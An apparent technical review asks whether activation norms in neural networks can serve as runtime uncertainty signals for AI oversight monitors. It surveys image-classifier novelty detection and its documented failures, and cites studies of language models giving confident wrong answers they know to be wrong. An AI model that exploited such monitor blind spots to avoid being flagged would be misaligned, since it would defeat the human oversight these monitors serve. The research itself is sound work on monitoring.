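# Can hidden activation norms serve as runtime uncertainty signals for AI oversight?

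## What an activation norm is and what a warning signal would have to show

An activation norm is the length of the vector of numbers that a neural network holds at one of its layers while it processes an input. Computing it takes a single pass over numbers the network has already produced, so it adds almost no computation, and it needs neither labelled data nor a second model. Image classifiers often produce shorter vectors for pictures unlike those in their training data, because training rewards long vectors for the classes it covers. Developers could therefore monitor a deployed system by recording the norm for each input and calling in a person when it falls outside its usual range. Researchers have since looked for a similar signal in large language models, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

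Whether such a monitor would work depends on what the norm measures. People who propose it usually say the norm measures "uncertainty", which can mean at least five different things.

### Hidden states, layers and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which transforms a vector and passes the result on. The vector at one layer for one input is called a hidden state, or activation vector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides an image classifier into two parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a vector at the penultimate layer, and a classification layer uses that vector to compute one score, or logit, per class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The length of the penultimate vector is the feature norm.

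Language models mostly use the transformer architecture, where hidden states have an extra regularity. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, every token has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer, or block, contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Neither replaces the running vector. Each adds to it, so that the state after block ℓ is

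$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention update} + \text{feed-forward update}.$$

After the last block, a matrix turns the final state into one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts these logits into probabilities for the next token.

Two measures of length are common. For a hidden state $h$ with $d$ entries,

$$\|h\|_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} |h_i|, \qquad \|h\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}.$$

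The vector (3, −4, 0, 0) has an L1 norm of 7 and an L2 norm of 5. The vector (2, −2, 2, −1) has the same L1 norm, but its L2 norm is only about 3.6, because squaring gives large entries more weight. A few extreme entries can therefore almost entirely determine the L2 norm. Here, "norm" alone means the L2 norm.

Since every block adds to the residual stream, the vector tends to grow. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models and recorded the hidden states before and after each normalisation step. Norms grew with depth, and they varied widely between tokens at the same layer. Transformers cope with this by rescaling a copy of the hidden state before each component reads it. The version in recent Llama models, RMSNorm, divides every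 entry by the root mean square of all the entries and multiplies it by a learned gain $g_i$:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} h_j^2}} = g_i\,\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h_i}{\|h\|_2}.$$

The root mean square of (3, −4, 0, 0) is 2.5. With all gains set to 1, the output is (1.2, −1.6, 0, 0), whose length is 2, the square root of the number of entries. Doubling the input to (6, −8, 0, 0) doubles its norm but leaves the output unchanged. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation. Gupta and colleagues show that it also produces a vector of length $\sqrt{d}$ before the learned scaling, regardless of the input's length.

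Each component's output therefore depends on the direction of the hidden state and hardly at all on its length. The same is true of the final step, because the state is normalised before the logits are computed. A final state and any positive multiple of it give identical next-token probabilities, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of uncertainty methods. Length still has an effect in the middle of the network. The components receive rescaled copies of the residual stream, but the stream itself keeps its full length, and the same update turns a long vector less than a short one. An update of length 1 at right angles to the stream rotates a vector of length 5 by about 11 degrees and a vector of length 50 by about 1 degree.

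### From many norms to one score

An image classifier produces one feature vector per image, and so one norm. A language model with 32 blocks that writes a 500-token answer produces 16,000 norms, and the monitor's designer has to choose among them. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) uses the norm of the residual stream at the output of one block, separately for each token. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) averages the norms at each layer over all the tokens of a response. In the models it studies, this average stays low through the early and middle layers and rises steeply in roughly the last quarter, so a threshold tuned on an early layer won't work on a late one.

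Pooling the token values into one score loses information, and what is lost depends on the pooling method. If one token in a 200-token answer has three times the usual norm, the mean rises by only one percent, which is too little to notice. The maximum would catch that token, but it also tends to rise with the length of the answer, because a long answer has more chances to contain an outlier. Scores built from output probabilities also require a choice of pooling method. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) uses the product of the token probabilities, corrected for length, and the average entropy per token.

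The order of pooling and taking the norm also matters. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of correctness signals in language models, pools the vectors over the response before it computes a score. With a norm as the score, this would measure the length of the pooled vector, which is a different quantity from the average of the token norms. For example, the vectors (3, −4) and (−3, 4) each have length 5, so their average norm is 5, but the average of the two vectors has length zero.

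### Five things called uncertainty

Uncertainty can be aleatoric, meaning it comes from irreducible ambiguity, or epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge that more data or context can reduce. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives a fair coin as an example of the first kind, since no amount of training data would improve on a forecast of 50 percent. Language can also create ambiguity. A model may have the answer to a question and still spread its probability over several correct phrasings, as Bakman, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*. The border between the two kinds is not firm. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) explains that if an observer could measure the coin's full physical state, the toss would no longer be a matter of chance, and any remaining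 uncertainty would come from a lack of knowledge.

An input is novel, or out-of-distribution (OOD), if it comes from a different source than the training data, and in-distribution if it comes from the same one. Li and colleagues argue that much of the research on detecting novel inputs confuses novelty with doubt about the label. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an airplane with high confidence, since the features that separate cats from dogs can happen to place the airplane far from the boundary between the two classes. In-distribution inputs can also have uncertain labels. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard training collection, show objects of several classes at once, so a model trained on ImageNet has good reason to divide its probability between the labels.

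That leaves the probability of error, meaning the chance that this particular output is wrong by some external standard, and the risk of harm, which weights that chance by how bad the consequences would be. Every pair among the five comes apart in at least one of these cases:

| Case | Irreducible ambiguity | Lack of knowledge | Novelty | Probability of error | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
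| A request to name any city in France | high | low | low | low | low |
| The birthday of an obscure local politician, guessed | low | high | low | high | low |
| A cartoon dog, correctly labelled by a classifier trained on photographs | low | low | high | low | low |
| A familiar quiz question, answered confidently and wrongly | low | low | low | high | low |
| A routine drug-dose question, answered correctly 99 times in 100 | low | low | low | low | high |

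Cases like the quiz question are easy to produce. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three open language models each trivia question six times and kept the questions that a model answered correctly every time. When they changed the wording of the prompt around these questions, the models got about 4 to 14 percent of them wrong, depending on the model, the question set and the wording. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

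That example shows that a model can give a wrong answer despite knowing the right one, but it doesn't show how confident the model was. A companion paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), also measured certainty and found that models can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when they know the right one. These errors are difficult for oversight because the input is ordinary and the output probabilities are high, so a monitor that checks for novel inputs or low output confidence would miss them.

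Most published results on "uncertainty" concern only one of the five. Liang and colleagues surveyed 159 papers on language models and found that 146 tested their scores against whether the answer was correct. Three used a target that covers ambiguous, unanswerable and novel inputs. The survey's classification of targets does not include risk of harm.

### How to tell whether a signal works

The most common metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three wrong answers have norms of 9, 7 and 4, and two right answers have norms of 8 and 3. The wrong answer has the higher norm in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC for detecting errors is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value far below 0.5 is also informative, provided evaluators choose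 the score's direction before the test.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses only one. The false positive rate at 95 percent detection is the share of harmless cases a monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the cases it should catch. Papers on novel inputs often reverse the roles. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar inputs pass, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. That share averaged above 60 percent across 14 models for common scores based on a classifier's outputs. Lower is better under either convention, but the two figures are not interchangeable.

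Neither measure accounts for how rare the bad cases are. If 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, a monitor that catches 95 percent of the errors with a false positive rate of 30 percent would flag 190 wrong outputs and 2,940 correct ones. A reviewer would find about one error in every sixteen flagged outputs.

A further question is whether the norm contributes anything beyond what the model's output already shows. Two output measures serve as the standard comparison: output confidence, the highest probability the model assigns to any class or next token, and predictive entropy,

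$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

which is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when every option is equally likely. Partial correlation tests for a contribution beyond them. It is the correlation left between two quantities once the influence of a third has been taken out:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the norm correlates at 0.4 with error and at 0.8 with entropy, and entropy correlates at 0.5 with error. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5, which is zero, so entropy fully accounts for the norm's correlation with error. Carmichael applies the same idea to ranks by converting every variable to its rank order, subtracting from each what the control variables predict, and correlating the remainders.

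### The case for norm monitoring in five premises

The proposal to use activation norms for oversight rests on five claims, which need separate evidence.

1. The norm changes with how familiar the input is.
2. In language models, that change is not mostly due to irrelevant causes.
3. The norm follows the model's uncertainty.
4. It reveals errors that the output probabilities miss.
5. A flag built on it catches outputs that matter, at a tolerable cost.

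These do not strictly build on one another, since a norm could follow next-token entropy without responding to novelty, or the reverse. The direction of the signal may also differ. Short vectors mark unfamiliar pictures in classifiers, while Zhang and colleagues associate long vectors in language models with demanding reasoning steps and higher entropy. A monitor that flags only short vectors would miss these long-vector cases, and one that flags both short and long vectors would have two sources of false alarms.

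Irrelevant causes are a greater concern in language models than in classifiers because the norm varies with depth and from token to token for reasons unrelated to familiarity. For example, if a model gave punctuation marks longer vectors than nouns, the average norm of an answer would partly measure its style.

Zhang and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.67 between the norm and the entropy of the final output, in four models and across the last quarter of the layers. This supports the claim that the norm tracks uncertainty. But anyone who can read hidden states can also read the output probabilities without extra work, so the more closely the norm tracks those probabilities, the less it can help catch errors they miss.

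The norm could in principle add information that the output lacks. The final normalisation removes length, so two hidden states can differ in norm and give the same probabilities. Whether that difference helps predict correctness is an empirical question, and the first evidence is modest. Liang and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal or output values, to predict whether answers were right. For the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, output features gave an AUROC of 0.884, and adding hidden-state features raised it to 0.908. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the rise was from 0.803 to 0.807. Those probes used far more information than the norm and learned from labelled answers. Another kind of probe might extract more, but these results give little reason to expect a large gain from the norm alone, used without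 training.

Even if a norm did reveal extra errors, reviewers would need time to check the outputs it flags. How much time depends on the flag rate, the share of all outputs that a monitor sends for review. Carmichael evaluates monitors at a flag rate of 20 percent, so a person reviews one output in five. A bank might accept that for loan decisions, but it would be unworkable for a chat service with millions of users. Flagging a random fifth of the outputs would already catch about a fifth of the errors, and flagging the fifth with the lowest output confidence would usually catch more. A norm-based flag has to catch more errors than the confidence-based one, or different errors, and those errors have to be serious enough to justify the review.

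## Why familiar inputs produce larger norms in image classifiers

The first of the five premises, that the norm changes with how familiar an input is, comes from work on image classifiers. A simple explanation of the effect covers part of the evidence. A more general explanation is that the norm is itself a confidence score. Which explanation is right matters for oversight, because if the norm is a second confidence score, it would probably miss much of what the existing one misses.

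### Length and the training loss

In a standard image classifier the penultimate features go straight into the classification layer, with no normalisation in between. Leaving out bias terms, the logit for class $k$ is

$$v_k = w_k \cdot f = \|f\|_2\,\|w_k\|_2\cos\theta_k,$$

where $f$ is the feature vector, $w_k$ the weight vector of the class and $\theta_k$ the angle between them. The length of $f$ multiplies every logit, so doubling the features doubles the gaps between logits, and softmax depends only on those gaps. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the favoured class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. Doubling the features widens the gap to 4 and raises the probability to 0.98.

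Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the right class. In the example, doubling the features cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02 if the favoured class is right, but raises it from 2.13 to 4.02 if that class is wrong. Training therefore favours longer feature vectors on images the classifier gets right, which by the end usually means nearly all the training images. Softmax never reaches a probability of 1, so for these images a longer vector always lowers the loss a little further. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2022) gives this account of why trained classifiers have long feature vectors.

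Training does not directly lengthen the vectors for unfamiliar images. A classifier produces long vectors when its filters respond strongly to patterns typical of the training classes, and an image without those patterns activates fewer filters. But the loss does not force the vector for an unfamiliar image to be short. If the image happens to contain those patterns, its vector can be as long as a familiar image's.

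Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the cross-entropy account is not general. When they trained a network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the norms fell overall during training, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images stayed clear. A weaker version of the account is still consistent with this result, because weight decay acts on the weights regardless of the input, while the loss still pushes norms up only on images like the training ones.

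The design of their main experiments is harder to reconcile with it. They rescaled the network's final embedding to a fixed length before computing the logits, so lengthening the hidden features had little or no effect on the class probabilities. The cross-entropy account gives no reason to expect a gap in such a network, and they found one anyway. (Language models also normalise their final state, so the simple account does not carry over to them directly.)

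### Early observations

Researchers used the effect for several years before anyone explained it. Park and colleagues trace its first use for detecting novel inputs to a 2018 paper by Dhamija, Günther and Boult, who found that embeddings tend to have larger norms for known inputs than for unknown ones. The paper was about open-set recognition, in which a classifier has to reject objects from classes it wasn't trained on. Face-recognition researchers saw the same pattern with strangers' faces and based a score on it for rejecting them. Others used the norm to distinguish people from the background in person search, where software looks for one individual across many scenes.

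Another face recognition group used the norm to grade the quality of a photograph. This complicates the earlier use, because a short vector may come from a stranger or from a blurred picture of a known person, and the norm alone is not enough to tell which.

### The norm as a hidden classifier's confidence

Park and colleagues argue that the feature norm is the confidence of a classifier concealed in the network. Their proof concerns a plain network of fully connected layers with an activation function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Take one hidden layer with activations $a$. Each later layer multiplies by a weight matrix and then switches some units off. For a given input $x$, everything after the chosen layer therefore amounts to one matrix $C(x)$, and the final logits are

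$$\psi(x) = C(x)\,a.$$

At the last hidden layer, $C$ is the matrix of classification weights. At earlier layers it varies with the input, because different inputs switch off different units.

The next step throws away the size of the entries in $C$ and keeps their signs. Row $k$ becomes a vector $b_k$ with +1 wherever the weight is positive and −1 everywhere else. These sign vectors define the hidden classifier, whose logits are

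$$\bar\psi_k(x) = \sum_i b_{ki}\,a_i.$$

A hidden logit is thus the sum of the activations with some signs flipped, so it cannot exceed the sum of their absolute values, which is the L1 norm. A class whose signs match those of the activations on every active unit has a logit equal to the norm, so the norm equals the largest hidden logit. For example, suppose the activations are (3, 0, 1, 0), which have an L1 norm of 4. A class with signs (+, −, +, −) has a hidden logit of 3 + 1 = 4, while a class with signs (+, +, −, −) has a hidden logit of 3 − 1 = 2.

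Up to this point the argument is arithmetic. The substantive claim is that training brings the sign vector of the right class into line with the activations, and the theorem states that the L1 norm then converges to the largest hidden logit. Where the match is imperfect, the error has a bound:

$$0 \le \|a\|_1 - \bar\psi_k(x) \le \|a\|_\infty\,\|\text{sign}(a) - b_k\|_1.$$

Here $\|a\|_\infty$ is the largest activation, and a unit that is off has sign −1. For the class with signs (+, +, −, −), two signs differ by 2 each, for a total of 4, so the bound is 3 × 4 = 12, while the true gap is 2. The bound can be far looser in a layer with hundreds of units, because it multiplies every mismatched sign by the largest activation.

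The sufficient condition for equality is strong. Training must align the features with the right class's weights until the signs match on every unit, and must turn the features more than 90 degrees away from the sign vectors of all the other classes. The main proof omits bias terms, and the result survives them only if the biases are not what does the classifying. It also concerns the L1 norm. The L2 norm obeys a looser relation,

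$$\|a\|_2 \le \|a\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|a\|_2,$$

and with $d = 512$ units the upper limit is about 23 times the lower one, so the two norms can rank a pair of images in opposite orders.

The theorem shows that the norm and the hidden confidence agree, but not that unfamiliar images have small norms. For that, Park and colleagues rely on earlier theory that classifiers are less confident on unfamiliar inputs under certain regularity conditions. If the largest hidden logit of an unfamiliar image falls below that of every familiar image by more than the error bound, its norm is smaller too. Anything that makes classifiers less confident on unfamiliar inputs, or prevents this, therefore affects the norm as well.

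### Tests with real and meaningless labels

Park and colleagues tested whether training aligns the signs by training a network with five hidden layers of 512 units on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Over 200 passes through the data, the hidden classifiers became more accurate and more certain, the signs came closer to matching, and the difference between the norm and the largest hidden logit shrank. The trends were similar for other activation functions and for pictures of digits. The difference did not follow the sign mismatch exactly, which is consistent with the theory because matching signs guarantee equality but are not required for it.

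They also used the hidden confidence itself to detect unfamiliar images. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC averaged 0.942 across five collections of such images, compared with 0.924 for the L1 norm. The scores would be identical if the two quantities were equal, so the theorem is evidently an approximation in a real network, though a fairly close one.

The theorem does not depend on what the classes mean, so the effect should appear with any labels that make the network tell images apart. Park and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18 on the same CIFAR-10 photographs under five labelling schemes. They measured how well the L1 norm of the last hidden layer separated CIFAR-10 from six other image collections, first using the CIFAR-10 training photographs and then using new ones.

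| Labelling scheme | Separates unfamiliar images from training photographs? | Carries over to new CIFAR-10 photographs? |
|---|---|---|
| Real object classes | yes | yes |
| A separate class for every photograph | yes | no |
| A separate class for every photograph, with altered copies of it | yes | yes |
| One of two labels, assigned at random | yes | no |
| The same label for every photograph | no | nothing to carry over |

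A network can fit random labels only by memorising individual photographs, and it then produces larger norms for those photographs but not for new pictures of cats and trucks. Training with cropped or recoloured copies restores the larger norms for new pictures, because each class then groups images that resemble one another. A deployed monitor processes mostly new images, so it depends on this grouping. "Familiar" in the first premise therefore has to mean similar to the training data in ways that the training task made relevant.

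Detection also improved as activation entropy increased. Park and colleagues use this term for how much a unit varies between on and off across images. It is highest for a unit that is on for half the images and zero for one that is always on. In the network with a single label for everything, nearly all photographs produced the same pattern of active units, and entropy had no consistent relation to detection.

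### The negative-aware norm

With ReLU, a silent unit contributes zero to the L1 norm whether training pushed it firmly down or barely at all. Yet silencing the units that argue against the right class is half of what makes the hidden classifier confident. Park and colleagues capture this half by counting. Their negative-aware norm divides the L1 norm by the number of active units, written $\|a\|_0$:

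$$\|a\|_{\text{NAN}} = \frac{\|a\|_1}{\|a\|_0}.$$

With ReLU, the negative-aware norm is the average activation of the active units. Suppose a familiar image activates 4 units at 2.5 each and an unfamiliar one activates 20 units at 0.6 each. Their L1 norms are 10 and 12, so the L1 norm ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar. Their negative-aware norms are 2.5 and 0.6, which correctly ranks the familiar image higher.

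Park and colleagues compared the negative-aware norm with other detectors on ImageNet, using the larger network ResNet-50 and four collections of unfamiliar images. The norm had an average AUROC of 0.923 and a false positive rate (here the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar) of 31.6 percent, compared with 0.869 and 50.1 percent for output confidence. A nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance from an image's features to stored training features, scored 0.903 and 44.4 percent. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour detector had a slightly higher AUROC than the norm, 0.955 against 0.950. The norm's results were competitive for 2023, and it needs no labels, stored data or tuning.

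The improvement over the plain norm depends heavily on the network and the layer. Some networks had a projection head, a small extra network between the main features and the final embedding.

| Network | Layer measured | AUROC, L1 norm | AUROC, negative-aware norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | pooled features | 0.933 | 0.936 |
| ResNet-18 with projection head, CIFAR-10 | hidden layer of the head | 0.924 | 0.949 |
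| ResNet-50, ImageNet | pooled features | 0.871 | 0.863 |
| ResNet-50 with projection head, ImageNet | hidden layer of the head | 0.580 | 0.923 |

In the last row, the plain L1 norm is only a little better than guessing. This fits poorly with the theory, because the theorem equates the L1 norm with confidence. In a wider test on seven collections of unfamiliar images, the AUROC was 0.604 for the L1 norm, 0.844 for the count of active units alone, and 0.874 for the negative-aware norm. So on ImageNet, the number of active units was far more useful for detection than how strongly they fired. The theorem explains why a norm could work as a detector, but it does not predict which networks will have a useful one.

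Park and colleagues also tried a vision transformer, an image classifier with the same basic design as a language model. Its output passes through LayerNorm, which can cancel the information in the norm, so they had to add and train a projection head before they could use the negative-aware norm. The norm then reached 0.856, close to the nearest-neighbour detector's 0.859.

### Choosing the layer

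Yu and colleagues found a different problem with the plain norm. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images produced large activations in the last block of layers, so their norms overlapped with those of familiar images. The two groups were much easier to separate one block earlier.

Their score, FeatureNorm, works on the output of any convolutional block. Such a block produces a set of channels, each a grid of numbers recording where in the picture one filter responds. FeatureNorm sets negative values to zero, takes the L2 norm of each channel and averages over the $M$ channels:

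$$\text{FeatureNorm}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sqrt{\sum_{w,h}\max(z_m(w,h),0)^2}.$$

The best block is the one that most widely separates familiar from unfamiliar images, but developers usually have no examples of the unfamiliar images their system will receive once deployed. Yu and colleagues made substitutes by cutting each training picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces, which keeps the colours and textures but destroys the object. For every block, they divided the FeatureNorm of the original by that of its shuffled copy, averaged this NormRatio over the training set, and chose the block with the highest average. This was the second-to-last block in three of six networks, the third-to-last in one and the last in two. In the networks they examined block by block, the chosen block was also the best at detecting real unfamiliar images.

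FeatureNorm sometimes outperformed competing scores by a wide margin. With WideResNet, a wider variant of ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10, it wrongly accepted 13.5 percent of unfamiliar images as familiar, compared with 28.7 percent for the best competing score. With VGG16, an older convolutional design, on ImageNet, the figures were 27.6 and 53.5 percent. On ResNet-50, two competing scores did better than FeatureNorm. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the order of operations inside ResNet blocks. They say batch normalisation, which standardises values using statistics from the training data, can inflate the response to unusual inputs. When they moved this step to the start of each block in ResNet-18, the average false positive rate fell from 25.7 to 21.0 percent.

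Their results also show that the norm responds to how busy a picture is. The benchmark includes LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, in cropped and shrunken versions. With the network VGG11, FeatureNorm wrongly accepted 3 percent of the cropped images as familiar and 71 percent of the shrunken ones. Shrinking a whole scene packs more edges into the same area, and edges activate the early layers whatever the picture contains. Yu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks have more late layers in which this extra activation can fade, and WideResNet accepted only 8 percent of the shrunken images.

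Park and colleagues found that detection improved towards the last hidden layer of their ResNet-18, while Yu and colleagues found that the last block of their ResNet-18 performed worse than the one before. The two groups used different norms and different training set-ups, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. A developer cannot choose the layer from theory and has to test the options on the network being used.

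### How norm scores rank now

Later comparisons have been less favourable. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared FeatureNorm with nine other scores that need no retraining. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, and ImageNet-100 is a hundred-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training data and network | AUROC, FeatureNorm | AUROC, output confidence | AUROC, best of the ten | FeatureNorm's rank |
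|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 0.931 | 0.921 | 0.938 | 4th |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.973 | 0.925 | 0.973 | 1st |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.801 | 0.793 | 0.883 | 8th |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.769 | 0.824 | 0.888 | 10th |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 0.838 | 0.846 | 0.924 | 9th |

FeatureNorm's only first-place result matches the figures of Yu and colleagues to the last digit, so it is probably not an independent replication. With more classes, FeatureNorm drops to the bottom of the ranking. Its averages also hide extreme variation between image collections. With ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, it failed to flag 10 percent of the cropped LSUN scenes and 97 percent of the shrunken ones. At the usual threshold, it still had a lower average false positive rate than output confidence in all five settings, because it did so well on some collections. A developer who doesn't know what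 kind of unfamiliar images to expect can't count on this advantage.

More recent benchmarks mostly omit the raw norm, so they provide only indirect evidence about it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. No detector was best for every version. Modern training recipes that blend images together or soften the labels compress the feature space, and performance dropped most for detectors that rely on the outputs or on particular properties of the activations. The norm is such a property, so detectors based on it would probably do worse too, although the paper did not test this.

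*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) included two scores that combine a norm with directional information, and both were among the more frequent top performers on convolutional networks. In an exploratory part of the analysis, scores unaffected by the norm replaced norm-sensitive scores as top performers for images very unlike the training data.

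The hardest test so far uses pictures close to the known classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that the original labels call an electric ray. The paper tests 21 methods of detecting such images on eight classifiers. For six of the eight, the lowest false positive rate came from a form of Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, after allowing for their spread. All six winning methods first rescale the features to unit length, which discards the norm. Even the best pairing of method and classifier accepted 64 percent of these images as belonging to the known classes. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the assumption behind the negative-aware norm fails outright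 in some models. Some training methods strengthen the tendency of familiar inputs to produce larger norms.

### Shared blind spots

If the norm is a hidden classifier's confidence, it should fail where confidence fails. Park and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. On close-up photographs of textures, which look nothing like ImageNet's objects, the negative-aware norm accepted 43 percent of the images as familiar, while the best distance-based detector accepted 12 percent. They attribute the difference to classifiers' overconfidence on inputs far from the training data. The same problem arises when a cat-and-dog classifier labels an airplane with high confidence. If the airplane strongly activates the features that identify dogs, the norm is large.

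The norm overlaps only partly with output confidence. Yu and colleagues rescaled the final features to the norm from the block they had chosen, kept the direction unchanged, and recomputed the output confidence. In ResNet-18, the false positive rate fell from 50.6 to 35.6 percent. An earlier layer therefore held information about novelty that the output had lost. This is the best evidence from image classifiers that a norm can add information beyond the output probabilities.

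That gain applies to strange images, but oversight must also catch mistakes on ordinary ones. In the logit formula, a longer vector with the same angles makes the top class more probable, whether or not that class is correct. A familiar-looking image with a long vector in the wrong direction therefore produces a confident error, which a monitor that flags short vectors would miss. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested error detection on familiar images separately. Of their 22 scores, two of which contain a norm, simple scores based on the output probabilities were the strongest for both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

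## When the norm misleads as a detector of unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that flags short vectors works only if unfamiliar images have short vectors. In many large classifiers, unfamiliar images produce vectors at least as long as those of familiar ones. The clearest evidence comes from research on the Mahalanobis distance, a different detector that performed erratically on large classifiers until researchers removed the norm from its calculation.

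### The Mahalanobis distance

To measure how far an image lies from the training classes with the Mahalanobis distance, a developer first computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ from the training images, and then a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together. The matrix records how widely features scatter around their class means in each direction. For a new image with features $f$, the distance to class $c$ is

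$$d(f, c) = (f-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu_c),$$

and the detector uses the smallest distance to any class. Suppose there are two features, with variances of 4 and 1. An image 2 units from the nearest class mean along the first feature has a distance of 4/4 = 1. An image 2 units away along the second has a distance of 4/1 = 4, because so large a deviation is more unusual there.

The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and that every class has the same spread. In a Gaussian with many dimensions, nearly all vectors have about the same norm. With 1,024 independent features of variance 1 and a class mean of norm 20, the norms would average about 38 and typically fall within 1 of that average.

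Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein tested this prediction in *Mahalanobis++*. Their main example was SwinV2-B, a vision transformer that correctly labels 87.1 percent of ImageNet's test images. The norms of its activation vectors varied far more than they would under a Gaussian distribution, both between and within classes, and some vectors were extremely long.

### Why short vectors pass as familiar

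In SwinV2-B, the norm largely determined the Mahalanobis distance. Images with longer vectors had larger distances, whether or not the images were familiar. Müller and Hein attribute this to the large differences in average norm between classes.

Such differences can bring the zero vector close to a class. Suppose class A has its mean at (4, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, while class B has its mean at (0, 12) and a standard deviation of 4. If the classes are equally common, the shared variance is the average of 1 and 16, or 8.5. The zero vector is four of class A's own standard deviations from its mean, which should make it very unusual, but its distance is only 16/8.5, or 1.9, under the shared variance. A class B image two standard deviations from its mean has a distance of 64/8.5, or 7.5, so the detector ranks the zero vector as far more familiar than that image.

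Müller and Hein then changed the norm directly by multiplying SwinV2-B's features for unfamiliar images by a constant, leaving the features of familiar images unchanged. The unfamiliar images came from NINCO, a collection of pictures that show none of ImageNet's thousand classes. At the usual threshold, which lets 95 percent of familiar images pass, the detector accepted 58 percent of the NINCO images when their feature vectors had their original length. It accepted none when the vectors were twice as long and all of them when the vectors were about half as long. It still accepted all of them when the constant was zero, which gave every image the same vector. Multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change a vector's direction, so length alone could determine whether the detector accepted all of the NINCO images or none.

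Black or single-colour pictures cause the same failure without any rescaling. They activate few of a network's filters, so their vectors are short. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with synthetic images of this kind and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10 percent of the images. The Mahalanobis distance failed 10 of the 17 tests with SwinV2-B and 14 with a vision transformer first trained to match pictures with captions.

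A monitor that flags short vectors would do better on blank pictures, but photographs of real objects are harder. Müller and Hein found that, across a range of models, NINCO images often had longer vectors than ImageNet images. This contradicts the assumption behind the negative-aware norm and other norm-based detectors that unfamiliar inputs have shorter vectors. A monitor that relies on this assumption would rank many unknown objects as more familiar than known ones. The norms also vary widely, so some NINCO images still have vectors so short that the Mahalanobis distance misses those images.

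### One architecture, different norms

How the norm behaves depends on a model's training, not only on its architecture. Müller and Hein compared several versions of ViT-B16, a standard vision transformer, that differed only in their training. In most of them, the norms varied widely across and within classes. But one version was trained with augreg, a tuned combination of image alterations and regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting), and its norms varied little and had no correlation with the Mahalanobis distance.

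A second version, augreg2, started from the same pretrained weights as augreg. Its developers changed the learning rate and the image alterations in the final round of training, which was enough to produce a very different distribution of norms. For these two versions and two others, the table gives the share of unfamiliar images that the Mahalanobis distance accepted as familiar, averaged over five collections.

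| ViT-B16 training recipe | ImageNet accuracy | Accepted, original features | Accepted, features rescaled to length 1 |
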